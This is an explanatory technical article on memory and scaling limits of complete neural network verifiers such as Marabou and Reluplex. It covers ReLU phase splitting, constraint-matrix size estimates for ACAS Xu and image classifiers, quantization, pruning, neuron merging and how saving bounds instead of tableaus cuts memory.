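# Memory and scaling limits of neural network verification, and what quantization changes

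## What a complete verifier does, and what quantization is

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on every input in a given set. Testing covers one input at a time, so it can expose an error but cannot rule one out when the set is infinite. A verifier treats the network as a mathematical function and analyzes its behavior over the whole set. This takes a great deal of computation, and a run can use up its time or the machine's memory before it produces an answer. Engineers often deploy networks in quantized form, with low-bit integers in place of real numbers. Quantization changes both the arithmetic that a verifier has to model and the function it has to analyze.

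### The verification problem

A neural network computes a function f that takes a list of input numbers x and returns a list of output numbers f(x). A verification query adds an input region C and an output property P, and asks whether

P(f(x)) holds for every x in C.

Tools usually answer by searching for a counterexample, an x in C for which P(f(x)) is false. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) frames the problem this way, using terms the field took from logic. The query is satisfiable (SAT) if a counterexample exists and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) if none does. UNSAT is the desired result because it means the property holds on the whole region.

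The same question can be written as a minimization problem. If P is a linear inequality on the outputs, adding one layer to the network turns it into the claim that a single number y is positive. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) shows how a few more layers handle properties that combine inequalities with "and" and "or". The property then holds exactly when the minimum of y over C is above zero. A verifier doesn't need to find that minimum, because any guaranteed lower bound above zero proves the property, and any input in C with y at or below zero is a counterexample.

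One standard query is local robustness. Suppose an image classifier gives an image x₀ the label c. The region C contains every image in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of x₀ by at most some small ε, and the property requires the score for c to exceed the score for every other label. A counterexample is an adversarial example, a slightly altered image that the network labels differently.

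The other running case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early design stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 MB. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested ten properties of these networks with a verifier of the same name. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the lowest score determines the advice. Under property 3, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost dead ahead and flying towards the drone, and both aircraft are fast. These limits on the five inputs form the region C, a box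 in five dimensions. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applied. It showed that property 8 was false by finding an input on which the network disagreed with the old lookup table. It ran out of time on property 7.

There are 186 of these queries, counting each property once for every network it applies to. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The queries are still used in the field's annual competition, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report a limit of 116 seconds for each in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

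### ReLUs and their phases

A neuron in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the result z through an activation function. Most work on complete verification concerns the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z). Its graph has two straight pieces that meet at z = 0. The ReLU is in its active phase when z is positive, where it outputs z, and in its inactive phase when z is negative, where it outputs zero. At z = 0, either phase applies.

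If the phase of every ReLU is fixed, the network becomes a linear function of its input, and each phase adds a linear inequality on that input. The verifier can then search for a counterexample by solving a linear program, which takes polynomial time with known algorithms. The problem is hard because the verifier doesn't know the phases in advance. Bounds can settle some of them. If a ReLU's input z provably lies between 0.3 and 5 for every network input in the region, the ReLU is always active, and the verifier doesn't have to try the other phase. If the lower bound on z is negative and the upper bound is positive, the ReLU is called unstable, and the verifier may have to try both phases.

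The difficulty of a query therefore depends on the region as well as the network. Katz and his co-authors checked local robustness on a single ACAS Xu network around five chosen points. At one point, the proof took 14,560 seconds for a radius of 0.1 and 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01. Narrower input ranges give narrower bounds, which leave fewer ReLUs unstable.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

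Bunel and colleagues use a network with two inputs and two ReLUs as their running example. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [−2, 2], and the network computes

- p = x₁ + x₂ and q = −x₁ − x₂
- a = max(0, p) and b = max(0, q)
- y = −a − b

The task is to prove that y > −5.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper bound forward through each step. Both p and q lie in [−4, 4], so both ReLUs are unstable. Both a and b lie in [0, 4], so y lies in [−8, 0]. The result is inconclusive, because the lower bound of −8 is below −5 but no input has been found that produces −8. No such input exists, because a and b would both have to be 4, which would require x₁ + x₂ to equal both 4 and −4. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats p and q as independent, when in fact q = −p.

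So split on the ReLU that computes a.

- **Active case.** Here p ≥ 0, and a = p. Since q = −p, q is at most zero and b = 0. That leaves y = −p, which is at least −4.
- **Inactive case.** Here p ≤ 0, and a = 0. Now q = −p lies between 0 and 4, so b = q and y = −q, again at least −4.

Every input falls under one of the two cases, and y stays above −5 in both, so the property holds. Two ReLUs allow four combinations of phases, but one split was enough because fixing the phase of one ReLU also fixed the phase of the other.

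If the property were y > −3, the same split would disprove it. In the active case, the bound of −4 is too low to prove the property, but all phases are now fixed, so the remaining linear program has an exact solution. That solution, x₁ = x₂ = 2, gives y = −4 and is a genuine counterexample.

A better bound would have made the split unnecessary. When the input of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output is never above the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The earlier verifier Planet relied on this relaxation. In the example, it gives a ≤ (p + 4)/2 and b ≤ (q + 4)/2. Since p + q = 0, adding the two gives a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4 without any case analysis. Tighter bounds take more computation on each subproblem but leave fewer subproblems to examine, and verifiers constantly trade one against the other.

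The general method is branch and bound. The verifier picks a subproblem, splits it, computes bounds on the parts, discards the parts that the bounds settle, and returns to the rest. Splits can also divide the input region, for instance by halving the range of x₁. Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex is a special case of branch and bound.

### Completeness and soundness

A verifier is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always either proves the property or returns a real counterexample. Branch and bound over ReLU phases is complete because the splitting ends once every phase is fixed, and each remaining subproblem is then a linear program. An incomplete verifier may finish and answer "unknown". SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries bound propagation, and stops without a result if the bounds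 are too loose. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 main-track instances without a graphics processor (GPU), while the winner settled 3,164 with one. Most of the instances SuperSimple settled were counterexamples, and it proved only 544 properties, compared with the winner's 1,982.

Soundness, a separate requirement, means that a verifier never reports a false property as proved. SobolBox, another entrant, estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling inputs and optimizing from the most promising ones. The true range can be wider than the estimate, so a "holds" verdict from SobolBox is strong evidence but not a proof.

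Floating-point arithmetic can also make a verifier unsound, even when its algorithm is correct. Reluplex used floating point because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Its implementation measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and repaired its equations when the error passed 10⁻⁶, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this did not guarantee soundness. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out that deployed networks usually compute in floating point, while solvers often treat them as real-valued. Their new version of the query format lets the user declare which type of number is meant.

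### Why the problem is hard, and what that implies for memory

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A short certificate can confirm that one exists, but no algorithm can answer every query in polynomial time unless P = NP. Katz and colleagues argued this by translating 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of three-part logical clauses can all be true together, into a network. The expression 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) acts as an "or" on inputs of 0 and 1, and the clause outputs add up to the number of clauses only if every clause is true. The translation also has to force continuous inputs to be 0 or 1. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) showed that the original device for this allows every value in between, and replaced it with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at 0 and at 1. The paper also repaired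 the proof that a short certificate exists. The original proof used the counterexample itself as the certificate, without showing that there is one of manageable length. The repaired proof uses a list of phases, which a linear program can check. The problem stays NP-complete with a single hidden layer and a single output. It becomes polynomial if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from the phases and not from the continuous inputs.

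With n unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for an ACAS Xu network with all 300 ReLUs unstable. Real runs explore far fewer because most branches close early, but they can still be long. Reluplex made 548,496 splits over roughly 50 hours on property 6.

The search does not necessarily need exponential memory. A depth-first search follows one branch at a time. It stores the choices along that branch so it can go back and try the alternatives, and it can discard finished branches. In the property 6 run, the search went through half a million splits, but they never nested more than 50 deep, so at most 50 were open at any moment. A verifier needs more memory if it keeps a list of all unsettled subproblems and picks the most promising, or works on many of them at once, because it has to store the whole list. Peak memory then depends on how many subproblems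 the verifier keeps and how much it stores for each, and the length of the run alone determines neither.

### The main tools

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classical algorithm for linear programs, to networks with ReLUs. It lets a candidate solution temporarily violate some ReLU constraints, repairs them one by one, and splits only on a ReLU that has needed repair several times. Marabou began as a from-scratch reimplementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the current design, a sound and complete search that replaces the Reluplex procedure with DeepSoI, which minimizes the total violation of the activation constraints. Marabou came second in the 2023 competition and first among tools that run on ordinary processors, but it was not among the 13 entrants in 2026.

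The winner that year was alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with bound propagation on GPUs. Mixed-integer solvers, such as the commercial program Gurobi, are general-purpose tools. They accept linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a variable restricted to 0 or 1 can represent the phase of a ReLU. Marabou has an optional mode that sends the whole query to Gurobi, and alpha-beta-CROWN uses a mixed-integer formulation on smaller networks.

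### Quantization

Quantization replaces the real numbers in a network with integers of a few bits. For a group of values, such as the weights of one layer, an engineer or a calibration program picks a scale s, the gap between neighbouring representable values. A real number r then becomes the integer

k = clip(round(r / s), k_min, k_max),

and k stands for the real number s · k. With 8 signed bits, k runs from −128 to 127. Many schemes also add a fixed offset, so that the range need not centre on zero. Rounding moves a value by at most s/2. Clipping has no such limit, because it sends everything beyond the end of the range to the end. The weights go through this conversion once, before deployment. Intermediate values go through it at every layer while the network runs: the hardware multiplies and adds small integers, gets a wider integer, and rescales, rounds and clips the result before passing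 it on.

Quantization makes networks easier to run on phones, microcontrollers and vehicles, because an 8-bit weight takes a quarter of the space of a 32-bit one and integer arithmetic needs simpler circuits and less energy. Binarized networks use only one bit for weights or activations, which are either +1 or −1. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark consists of binarized networks, which its proposers chose because autonomous vehicles have limited computing power and energy.

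A quantized network computes a different function from the original. If all values in the earlier two-ReLU network are stored as 4-bit signed integers with a scale of 0.5, the integers −8 to 7 represent −4 to 3.5. At x₁ = x₂ = 2, both inputs become the integer 4. Their sum is 8, which clips to 7, so the output is −3.5 instead of the real-valued network's −4. No input in the region gives a lower quantized output, so the property y > −3.75 holds for the quantized network but not for the original.

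## How neurons and activations set the size of the problem

A complete verifier that works with linear constraints turns a network into variables and equations before it starts to search. The number of neurons determines how many variables and equations there are, and the weights determine how many coefficients are nonzero. The activation functions determine how many cases the verifier may have to try during the search.

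### From neurons to equations

Bunel and colleagues write out the two-ReLU network from the previous section in full, using seven variables (x₁, x₂, p, q, a, b and y), three linear equations and two ReLU constraints, a = max(0, p) and b = max(0, q).

Marabou 2.0 adds another variable and another equation for each ReLU. For a = max(0, p), the new variable s measures how far the output lies above the input:

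a − p − s = 0, where a ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0.

The gap s is zero in the active phase, and a is zero in the inactive phase. The verifier can therefore impose the active phase by lowering the upper bound of s to zero, and the inactive phase by lowering the upper bound of a to zero. Without s, imposing the active phase would require adding the equation a = p during the search. Wu and colleagues explain that adding an equation forces Marabou's simplex engine to recompute its tableau from scratch, while changing a bound leaves the equations unchanged.

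With a similar variable t for the other ReLU, the linear part of the problem is

- p − x₁ − x₂ = 0
- q + x₁ + x₂ = 0
- y + a + b = 0
- a − p − s = 0
- b − q − t = 0

That makes nine variables and five equations. A matrix with one row per equation and one column per variable has 45 entries, 15 of them nonzero.

The same count works for any fully connected ReLU network. If it has d₀ inputs, H ReLUs, d₁ outputs and W weights, then

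- variables: n = d₀ + 3H + d₁
- equations: m = 2H + d₁
- nonzero coefficients: W + 4H + d₁

Each ReLU adds three variables (its input, its output and the gap between them) and two equations (the weighted sum and the gap). A weighted-sum equation has one coefficient per incoming weight and one for the ReLU's input, and a gap equation has three. Biases are constants, so they go on the right-hand side. A box-shaped input region adds only bounds on the input variables rather than equations.

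These formulas describe the problem before any simplification and assume that no weight is zero. They leave out the slack variables that a simplex solver may add and the few extra rows that a complicated output property can require.

### Two networks worked through

An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs, six layers of 50 ReLUs each, and 5 outputs. It has 5 × 50 + 5 × 50 × 50 + 50 × 5 = 13,000 weights. The formulas give n = 5 + 900 + 5 = 910 and m = 600 + 5 = 605.

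For comparison, take a classifier for 28 × 28 greyscale images, with 784 inputs, four layers of 1,024 ReLUs and 10 outputs. It has 784 × 1,024 + 3 × 1,024² + 1,024 × 10 = 3,958,784 weights, which is small for an image model.

| | ACAS Xu network | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | 300 | 4,096 |
| Weights | 13,000 | 3,958,784 |
| Variables n | 910 | 13,082 |
| Equations m | 605 | 8,202 |
| Positions in the matrix | 550,550 | 107,298,564 |
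| Nonzero coefficients | 14,205 | 3,975,178 |
| Dense storage | 4.4 MB | 858 MB |
| Sparse storage | 0.17 MB | 48 MB |

Dense storage uses eight bytes, one 64-bit number, for every position in the matrix, including the zeros. Sparse storage keeps only the nonzero coefficients, which fill under 4% of the positions in either network's matrix because each equation involves only one neuron and the layer that feeds it. At eight bytes for each value and four for its column index, the classifier's matrix takes about 48 MB in sparse form.

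The classifier has about 14 times as many ReLUs as the ACAS Xu network, but its dense matrix is 195 times as large. In the formulas, n is close to 3H and m is close to 2H when the hidden layers dominate, so the matrix has about 6H² positions and takes about 48H² bytes. Growth is not exactly quadratic because inputs and outputs also add columns and rows. The 784 pixels account for 51 MB of the classifier's 858 MB. If all four layers doubled in width, the dense matrix would grow to 3.3 GB, slightly less than four times as large, because the number of pixels would stay the same.

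Either matrix fits in a laptop's memory, since 16 GB could hold 18 dense copies of the larger one. Whether a run exhausts memory therefore depends on what else the solver stores, such as saved copies of the matrix and other matrices computed from it. Storing a lower and an upper bound for every variable in the classifier takes only about 210 kB.

### Width, depth and convolution

Width and depth affect dense and sparse storage differently. If the classifier's 4,096 ReLUs were arranged in 16 layers of 256 instead of four layers of 1,024, the numbers of variables and equations would not change, so dense storage would stay at 858 MB. But the network would have only 1.19 million weights, and sparse storage would fall from 48 MB to 14 MB. Doubling the width of every hidden layer roughly quadruples both dense and sparse storage. Doubling the number of layers at a fixed width roughly quadruples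 dense storage but only about doubles sparse storage, because each layer connects only to its neighbours.

A convolutional layer, common in image networks, slides a small filter over the image and applies the same weights at every position, so the number of weights does not determine the number of equations. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, write the layer as an ordinary linear layer with a large matrix that is mostly zeros and repeats the filter's weights across its rows.

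A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. A layer of 32 filters, each covering a 3 × 3 patch in all three colour channels, has 32 × 27 = 864 distinct weights. Each filter fits into 30 × 30 positions, so the layer has 28,800 neurons, and each neuron needs its own equation. With ReLUs and their gap variables, the inputs and this layer require 89,472 variables and 57,600 equations. A dense matrix of that size takes 41 GB. Sparse storage takes about 11 MB, even though it repeats each shared weight 900 times. The model file would store the same layer in a few kilobytes.

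The number of parameters is a poor guide to how large a verification problem a convolutional network poses, and the number of activations is a better one. For these networks, a solver that stores matrices densely runs into difficulty far sooner than one that exploits their zeros.

### Pooling, normalization and smooth activations

Max-pooling, which often follows a convolution, keeps the largest value in each small window of neurons. Marabou 2.0 treats it like a ReLU with more linear pieces. For a 2 × 2 window, y = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), and the preprocessor introduces a gap y − xᵢ for each input. The window adds five variables, four equations and 12 coefficients, and a split on it has four cases, one for each input that could be the largest. Applied to the convolutional layer above, 2 × 2 pooling would also reduce the number of values passed to the next layer from 28,800 to 7,200.

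A verifier that supports only ReLUs can handle max pooling, since max(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁). A 2 × 2 window then takes three ReLUs, which have up to eight combinations of phases, instead of the window's four cases, one for each input that could be the maximum.

Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's value using statistics gathered in training, does not add to the count. It is a linear operation after training, so Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues fold it into the weights and biases of the previous layer (*Verification of Neural Networks*, 2020).

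Smooth activations have a smaller encoding but are harder to handle exactly. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) needs one variable for its input, one for its output, one weighted-sum equation and one nonlinear constraint. It needs no gap variable because it has no linear pieces to choose between. If the ACAS Xu networks used sigmoids, the dense matrix would have 610 columns and 305 rows and take about 1.5 MB, a third of the ReLU version. But a sigmoid can't be split into finitely many linear pieces, so the case analysis that makes ReLU verification complete does not apply.

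In Marabou 2.0, the solver that performs exact case splits supports ReLU, max, absolute value and several other piecewise-linear functions, but not sigmoid, tanh or softmax. A separate module refines the approximations of sigmoid and tanh by adding linear constraints where they are too coarse, but it does not do this for softmax. Softmax converts a list of scores into probabilities, each of which depends on every score. A softmax at the end of a classifier rarely causes difficulty, because it preserves the order of the scores and a verifier can ignore it when the property concerns only which label comes first. The verifier cannot ignore a softmax in the middle of a network.

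### How bounds shrink the problem before the search

The size of the matrix is a poor guide to how long the search will take. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) extends the limit of 2ⁿ phase combinations to other activations. If U neurons are unstable and each has at most K linear pieces, there are at most Kᵁ combinations. Each ReLU whose phase the verifier can fix before the search halves the maximum number of combinations. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, 2018) expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 are unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

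Fixing a ReLU's phase also removes rows and columns from the problem. If bounds show that a ReLU is always active, its output equals its input and its gap is zero, so two variables and one equation disappear. An always-inactive ReLU can be removed altogether, along with its incoming and outgoing weights. If bounds proved all 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network active, the problem would shrink from 910 variables and 605 equations to 310 and 305, and solving a single linear program would decide it. Marabou's preprocessor makes these simplifications when it finds that a ReLU constraint has become linear.

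Bounds matter in a second way for mixed-integer solvers. If p lies between l and u, the usual encoding of a = max(0, p), with a 0-or-1 variable δ for the phase, is

- a ≥ p and a ≥ 0
- a ≤ p − l(1 − δ)
- a ≤ uδ

Setting δ to 1 forces a = p, and setting it to 0 forces a = 0. To get a bound quickly, the solver temporarily lets δ take any value between 0 and 1. With l = −4 and u = 4, as in the small network, adding the last two inequalities gives a ≤ (p + 4)/2, which is the sloping line used earlier to prove the property without splitting. Tighter values of l and u bring that line closer to the ReLU. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, points out that only unstable neurons need the variable δ, so the problem has one δ per unstable neuron.

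The number of ReLU phases a verifier can settle depends on how it computes the bounds. Xiao and his co-authors give the example of one input z between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons, z + 2 and −z + 2. Both neurons are always active and their sum is always 4, but plain interval arithmetic puts the sum between 3 and 5. An improved version recognizes that the neurons are active and cancels the z terms. On image classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs in the third layer by 128.5%, and the improved version by less than 36.8%. The improved version takes more time and memory, and the team went back to the plain version when training larger networks because of memory constraints.

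Removing a ReLU whose phase is certain loses no precision in an exact encoding, but it can in an approximate one. Boyer (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, removed always-active neurons from a semidefinite relaxation, an incomplete method that tracks products of neurons as well as the neurons themselves. When always-active neurons outnumbered unstable ones by more than two to one, this cut computing time by more than 40% in all three formulations tested. The resulting bounds were looser, though the loss of precision shrank as the proportion of stable neurons grew.

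### Training for stability

An engineer who controls the training can aim for a network with fewer unstable ReLUs. Xiao and colleagues add a penalty of −tanh(1 + l·u) for each ReLU, where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on its input. The product l·u is negative exactly when the ReLU is unstable, which makes the penalty high. Training lowers the penalty by pushing both bounds to the same side of zero.

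On MNIST, with each pixel free to change by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a network trained with a strong version of the penalty had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as one trained without it. A mixed-integer verifier ran 65 times faster on average, but test accuracy fell by one percentage point. Milder penalties lowered accuracy by less than half a point and still gave speedups of 4 to 13 times across three perturbation sizes.

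These networks have two convolutional layers, each halving the image's width and height, and a final hidden layer of 100 neurons. Each network has 4,804 ReLUs, more than the fully connected classifier above. With the milder penalty, solving took an average of 0.49 seconds at a perturbation of 0.1.

The trade-off was much worse on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the penalty raised the share of images that the verifier could prove robust within two minutes from 7.09% to 20.27%, when pixels could change by 8/255. But test accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, and accuracy under a strong search for adversarial examples fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. By the second measure, the network became less robust even though it was easier to verify. The proof rate rose mainly because the verifier finished within its time limit more often.

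Networks that approximate smooth functions can lose less accuracy when trained to have fewer unstable neurons. Tsay trained small networks on standard two-input test functions, with the whole input range as the region. Without a penalty, all 75 ReLUs were unstable in the network with three layers of 25. A penalty on the width of the bounds reduced the number to between 32 and 43 on the two simpler functions. At that strength, test error was about the same as without the penalty for the three-layer networks (a ratio of 0.99, averaged over three functions), and 1.75 times as high with five layers. A penalty ten times stronger raised the error almost fivefold with three layers.

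In the same experiments, tightening the approximate bound did not change the number of unstable neurons. A different penalty, aimed at the gap between the approximate and exact bounds, almost closed that gap, but the mixed-integer solver still had to branch on the unstable neurons.

*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) also trains networks to have fewer unstable ReLUs, and replaces some ReLUs with linear functions. It attributes occasional out-of-memory errors on a network with 17 million parameters to the large number of unstable neurons. This is direct but anecdotal evidence that the number of unstable neurons affects memory as well as time.

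### Pruning

Pruning deletes parts of a trained network that contribute little to its output. The size formulas show that the effect on problem size depends on which parts are deleted. Setting a weight to zero removes one nonzero coefficient but leaves the numbers of variables and equations unchanged, so it reduces only sparse storage. Deleting a neuron removes three variables, two equations and every weight into and out of it. Deleting half the neurons in each hidden layer reduces dense storage to about a quarter of its original size.

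Guidotti and colleagues found support for this when they tested Marabou and two other tools on fully connected classifiers for MNIST and a similar set of clothing images. The complete verifiers mostly could not handle unpruned networks with 896 neurons and about 50,000 connections within ten minutes of processor time. The count of 896 appears to include the 784 input pixels, which would leave only about a hundred ReLUs. Time, not memory, limited these runs, and the tools date from 2020. Deleting neurons helped every tool, and with some settings a tool could verify every instance within the time limit. Deleting weights helped only on small networks, and only when most were removed, for example 90%.

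Xiao and his co-authors measured how weight pruning affects verification in experiments on MNIST. They started with a network trained to resist adversarial examples, which had a test accuracy of 99.17%. With an hour per image, the verifier could prove robustness for only 19% of the images it tried. Retraining with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights raised this to 82.17%, with just two minutes per image, and lowered accuracy to 99.00%. Setting all weights below 0.001 to zero raised the proportion to 89.13%, cut the average solve time from 22.0 to 11.7 seconds and lowered accuracy by another 0.01 points. Most of the gain in the proportion proved robust therefore came from training the network to have small weights, and pruning added a smaller but useful improvement.

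A pruned network computes a different function, so a proof about it does not automatically cover the original. One can either deploy the pruned network or bound the difference between the two. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves a condition for classifiers that uses such a bound. Suppose no output score differs between the two networks by more than τ anywhere in the region. The correct label's lead over its closest rival can then differ by at most 2τ, because one score may fall by τ while the other rises by τ. If the pruned network's lead exceeds 2τ throughout the region, the original classifies every input there correctly too. The hard part is finding a τ that is both guaranteed and small.

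### Merging neurons

Abstraction also produces a smaller network, but constructs it so that a proof carries over to the original without a separate error bound. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, do this by merging neurons so that the output can only go up. Suppose the property is an upper limit on

y = 8·max(0, 4x₁ − x₂) + 4·max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂),

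where x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. Raising either ReLU raises y. The method replaces the two with a single ReLU, gives it the larger of each pair of incoming weights and adds the outgoing weights together:

ȳ = 12·max(0, 4x₁ − x₂).

For every permitted input, ȳ is at least y. The maximum of ȳ is 48, so y never exceeds 50. If the limit were 45, the merged network would violate it at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, but this counterexample would be spurious because the original network outputs only 40 there. The verifier would then split the merged neuron and repeat the check. In the worst case, repeated splitting restores a network equivalent to the original, so the method is complete if the underlying verifier is.

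The method can merge only neurons that affect the final output in the same direction, but a neuron in a real network may raise the output along one path and lower it along another. Before merging, the method therefore replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies that together have the same effect. For ACAS Xu, this can raise the number of hidden neurons from 300 to 1,200. Full merging then leaves at most four neurons per layer, and the method splits some of them again if it finds spurious counterexamples.

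In runs that finished, Marabou reached its answer on a network with 268.8 nodes on average, compared with 310 in the original, counting inputs and outputs. This 13% reduction would shrink a dense matrix by roughly a quarter. In most cases the whole procedure was faster than Marabou alone. However, reducing the network lost precision, so the verifier had to make repeated refinements.

Merging can shrink a network much more when it takes the input region into account. For a given region, Ladner and Althoff compute bounds on each neuron's output and group neurons whose outputs all stay within a small tolerance of some value. They replace each group with a constant and add the possible error to the next layer as an interval. In one photograph of a truck, all 3,072 input values fell into 21 groups. On fully connected MNIST networks with two, four or six layers of 256 neurons, Ladner and Althoff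 could still verify every image in the test with reduced networks that kept 5% to 15% of the neurons. Their experiments used an incomplete verifier. A new region generally requires a new reduced network, though the same one works for any part of the original region. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) builds on this kind of merging so that a proof of the property for the merged network also yields one for the original.

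Merging neurons with a larger tolerance loses more precision. On a sigmoid network with six layers of 200 neurons, Ladner and Althoff kept 42% of the neurons at a tolerance of 0.005 and verified every image that they could verify on the full network. At a tolerance of 0.1, they kept 24% of the neurons but verified only 69% of those images. The ReLU version of the network kept about 55% of its neurons at both tolerances, while the proportion of images verified fell from 100% to 76%. Even a tolerance of 0.0001 left only 56% of the neurons. Almost all of the reduction came from ReLUs whose output stayed at or very near zero throughout the region, and coarser merging lost precision without making the network noticeably smaller.

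## What Marabou keeps in memory

The constraint matrix, which takes 858 MB for the 4,096-ReLU image classifier, is only part of what a verifier holds in memory. Marabou also keeps a second description of the network and the state of its search. In some modes, it also records what the search has ruled out. The description of the network has a fixed size once Marabou has loaded the query, but the record of the search can grow throughout the run.

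### From the input query to the tableau

Marabou first stores the query in an object called InputQuery. Wu and colleagues explain that this object numbers the variables from zero and stores the bounds separately from the linear equations and the activation constraints. Each equation needs entries only for the variables that occur in it, so the object should grow with the number of nonzero coefficients.

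A preprocessor then rewrites the query. It adds the gap variables, tightens bounds, removes ReLU constraints that have become linear, merges variables that must be equal and eliminates constants. This changes the variable numbering, so Marabou keeps a map from old numbers to new ones so that it can translate any counterexample back. The map takes one integer per variable, which is negligible.

The simplex engine works on what remains. The *Marabou Tutorial* writes the engine's input as a matrix A and two lists of bounds, l and u, where the variables V must satisfy A·V = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u. With m equations and n variables, the simplex method computes m "basic" variables from the other n − m, and moves between candidate solutions by exchanging a basic variable for a non-basic one. Each exchange requires solving equations with the basis matrix, which contains the m columns of A for the basic variables.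 Simplex solvers generally store this matrix as a product of simpler matrices, called a factorization, to avoid solving those equations from scratch each time. The factorization can be small if it exploits zeros, but it takes 8m² bytes if it fills up completely.

Wu and colleagues don't specify whether Marabou stores A densely, sparsely or both ways, and their measurements don't show which. Typical ACAS Xu runs peaked at about 57 MB, enough to hold a dozen dense copies of the matrix at 4.4 MB each. On the classifier, the choice would change memory use by hundreds of megabytes.

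Marabou's network-level reasoner holds the second description of the network, a graph of layers. Each layer records its weights, the layers that feed it, and which variable belongs to which neuron. The reasoner needs this graph to propagate bounds layer by layer at every new search state, and it passes any tighter bounds to the simplex engine. The user doesn't have to supply the graph, because Marabou tries to infer it from the constraints. If that fails, Marabou runs without the reasoner.

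The table estimates the main items for the two networks from the previous section, using eight bytes per number.

| Item | ACAS Xu network | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint matrix, sparse | 0.17 MB | 48 MB |
| Constraint matrix, dense | 4.4 MB | 858 MB |
| Basis factorization, if completely full | 2.9 MB | 538 MB |
| Reasoner's copy of the weights | 0.1 MB | 32 MB |
| Lower and upper bounds of all variables | 15 kB | 210 kB |

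Marabou can also use Gurobi in place of its own simplex engine. It then builds a version of the problem for Gurobi, which adds to the total memory use.

### Why memory follows the current path

When the simplex engine can't settle a subproblem, Marabou splits on a ReLU and searches each case in turn. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of such a search. The search keeps a stack of unsettled subproblems, each described by a list of the ReLU phases fixed so far. At each step, it removes the top subproblem and, if the bounds don't settle it, adds two, one for each phase of an undecided ReLU.

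A split removes one subproblem and adds two, so the stack grows by one each time the search goes a level deeper and shrinks by one each time a subproblem closes. If every branch closes only after 20 splits, the search visits about 2.1 million subproblems, but the stack never holds more than 21. Each entry is a list of at most 20 phases.

If the same algorithm used a priority queue instead of a stack, it could in the worst case open every subproblem at one level before going deeper, and would then hold about a million in memory at once.

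### Saving the tableau, or only the bounds

A depth-first search must restore the solver's earlier state when it returns to the second case of a split. The memory this takes depends on the depth of the path and the size of each saved state.

Early versions of Marabou saved the entire tableau state at every split, because imposing a phase could add an equation that had to be removed when backtracking. With the gap variables of version 2.0, a split only changes bounds. Wu and colleagues report that avoiding new equations cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. It also drastically reduced memory use, because Marabou no longer had to save the tableau.

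A dense m × n matrix has mn entries and a full set of bounds has 2n, so saving the matrix takes m/2 times as much memory as saving the bounds. That is about 300 times as much for ACAS Xu and 4,100 times for the classifier. The longest Reluplex run described earlier nested its splits up to 50 deep. At that depth, saving a dense ACAS Xu matrix at every split would take 220 MB, and saving all the bounds would take 0.7 MB. For the classifier, ten nested splits would take 8.6 GB with saved matrices and 2.1 MB with saved bounds.

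Marabou 2.0 keeps the bounds and the phase of each ReLU in context-dependent data structures, an idea Wu and colleagues borrowed from the general-purpose logic solver CVC4. Every split raises a counter called the context level. When the search backtracks and lowers the counter, the structures return to the values they had at that level.

### What the measurements show

Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 instances. Each run had one processor core, 8 GB of memory and an hour of processor time, and neither version used an external solver. Median peak memory use was 57 MB for version 2.0 and 604 MB for the early version.

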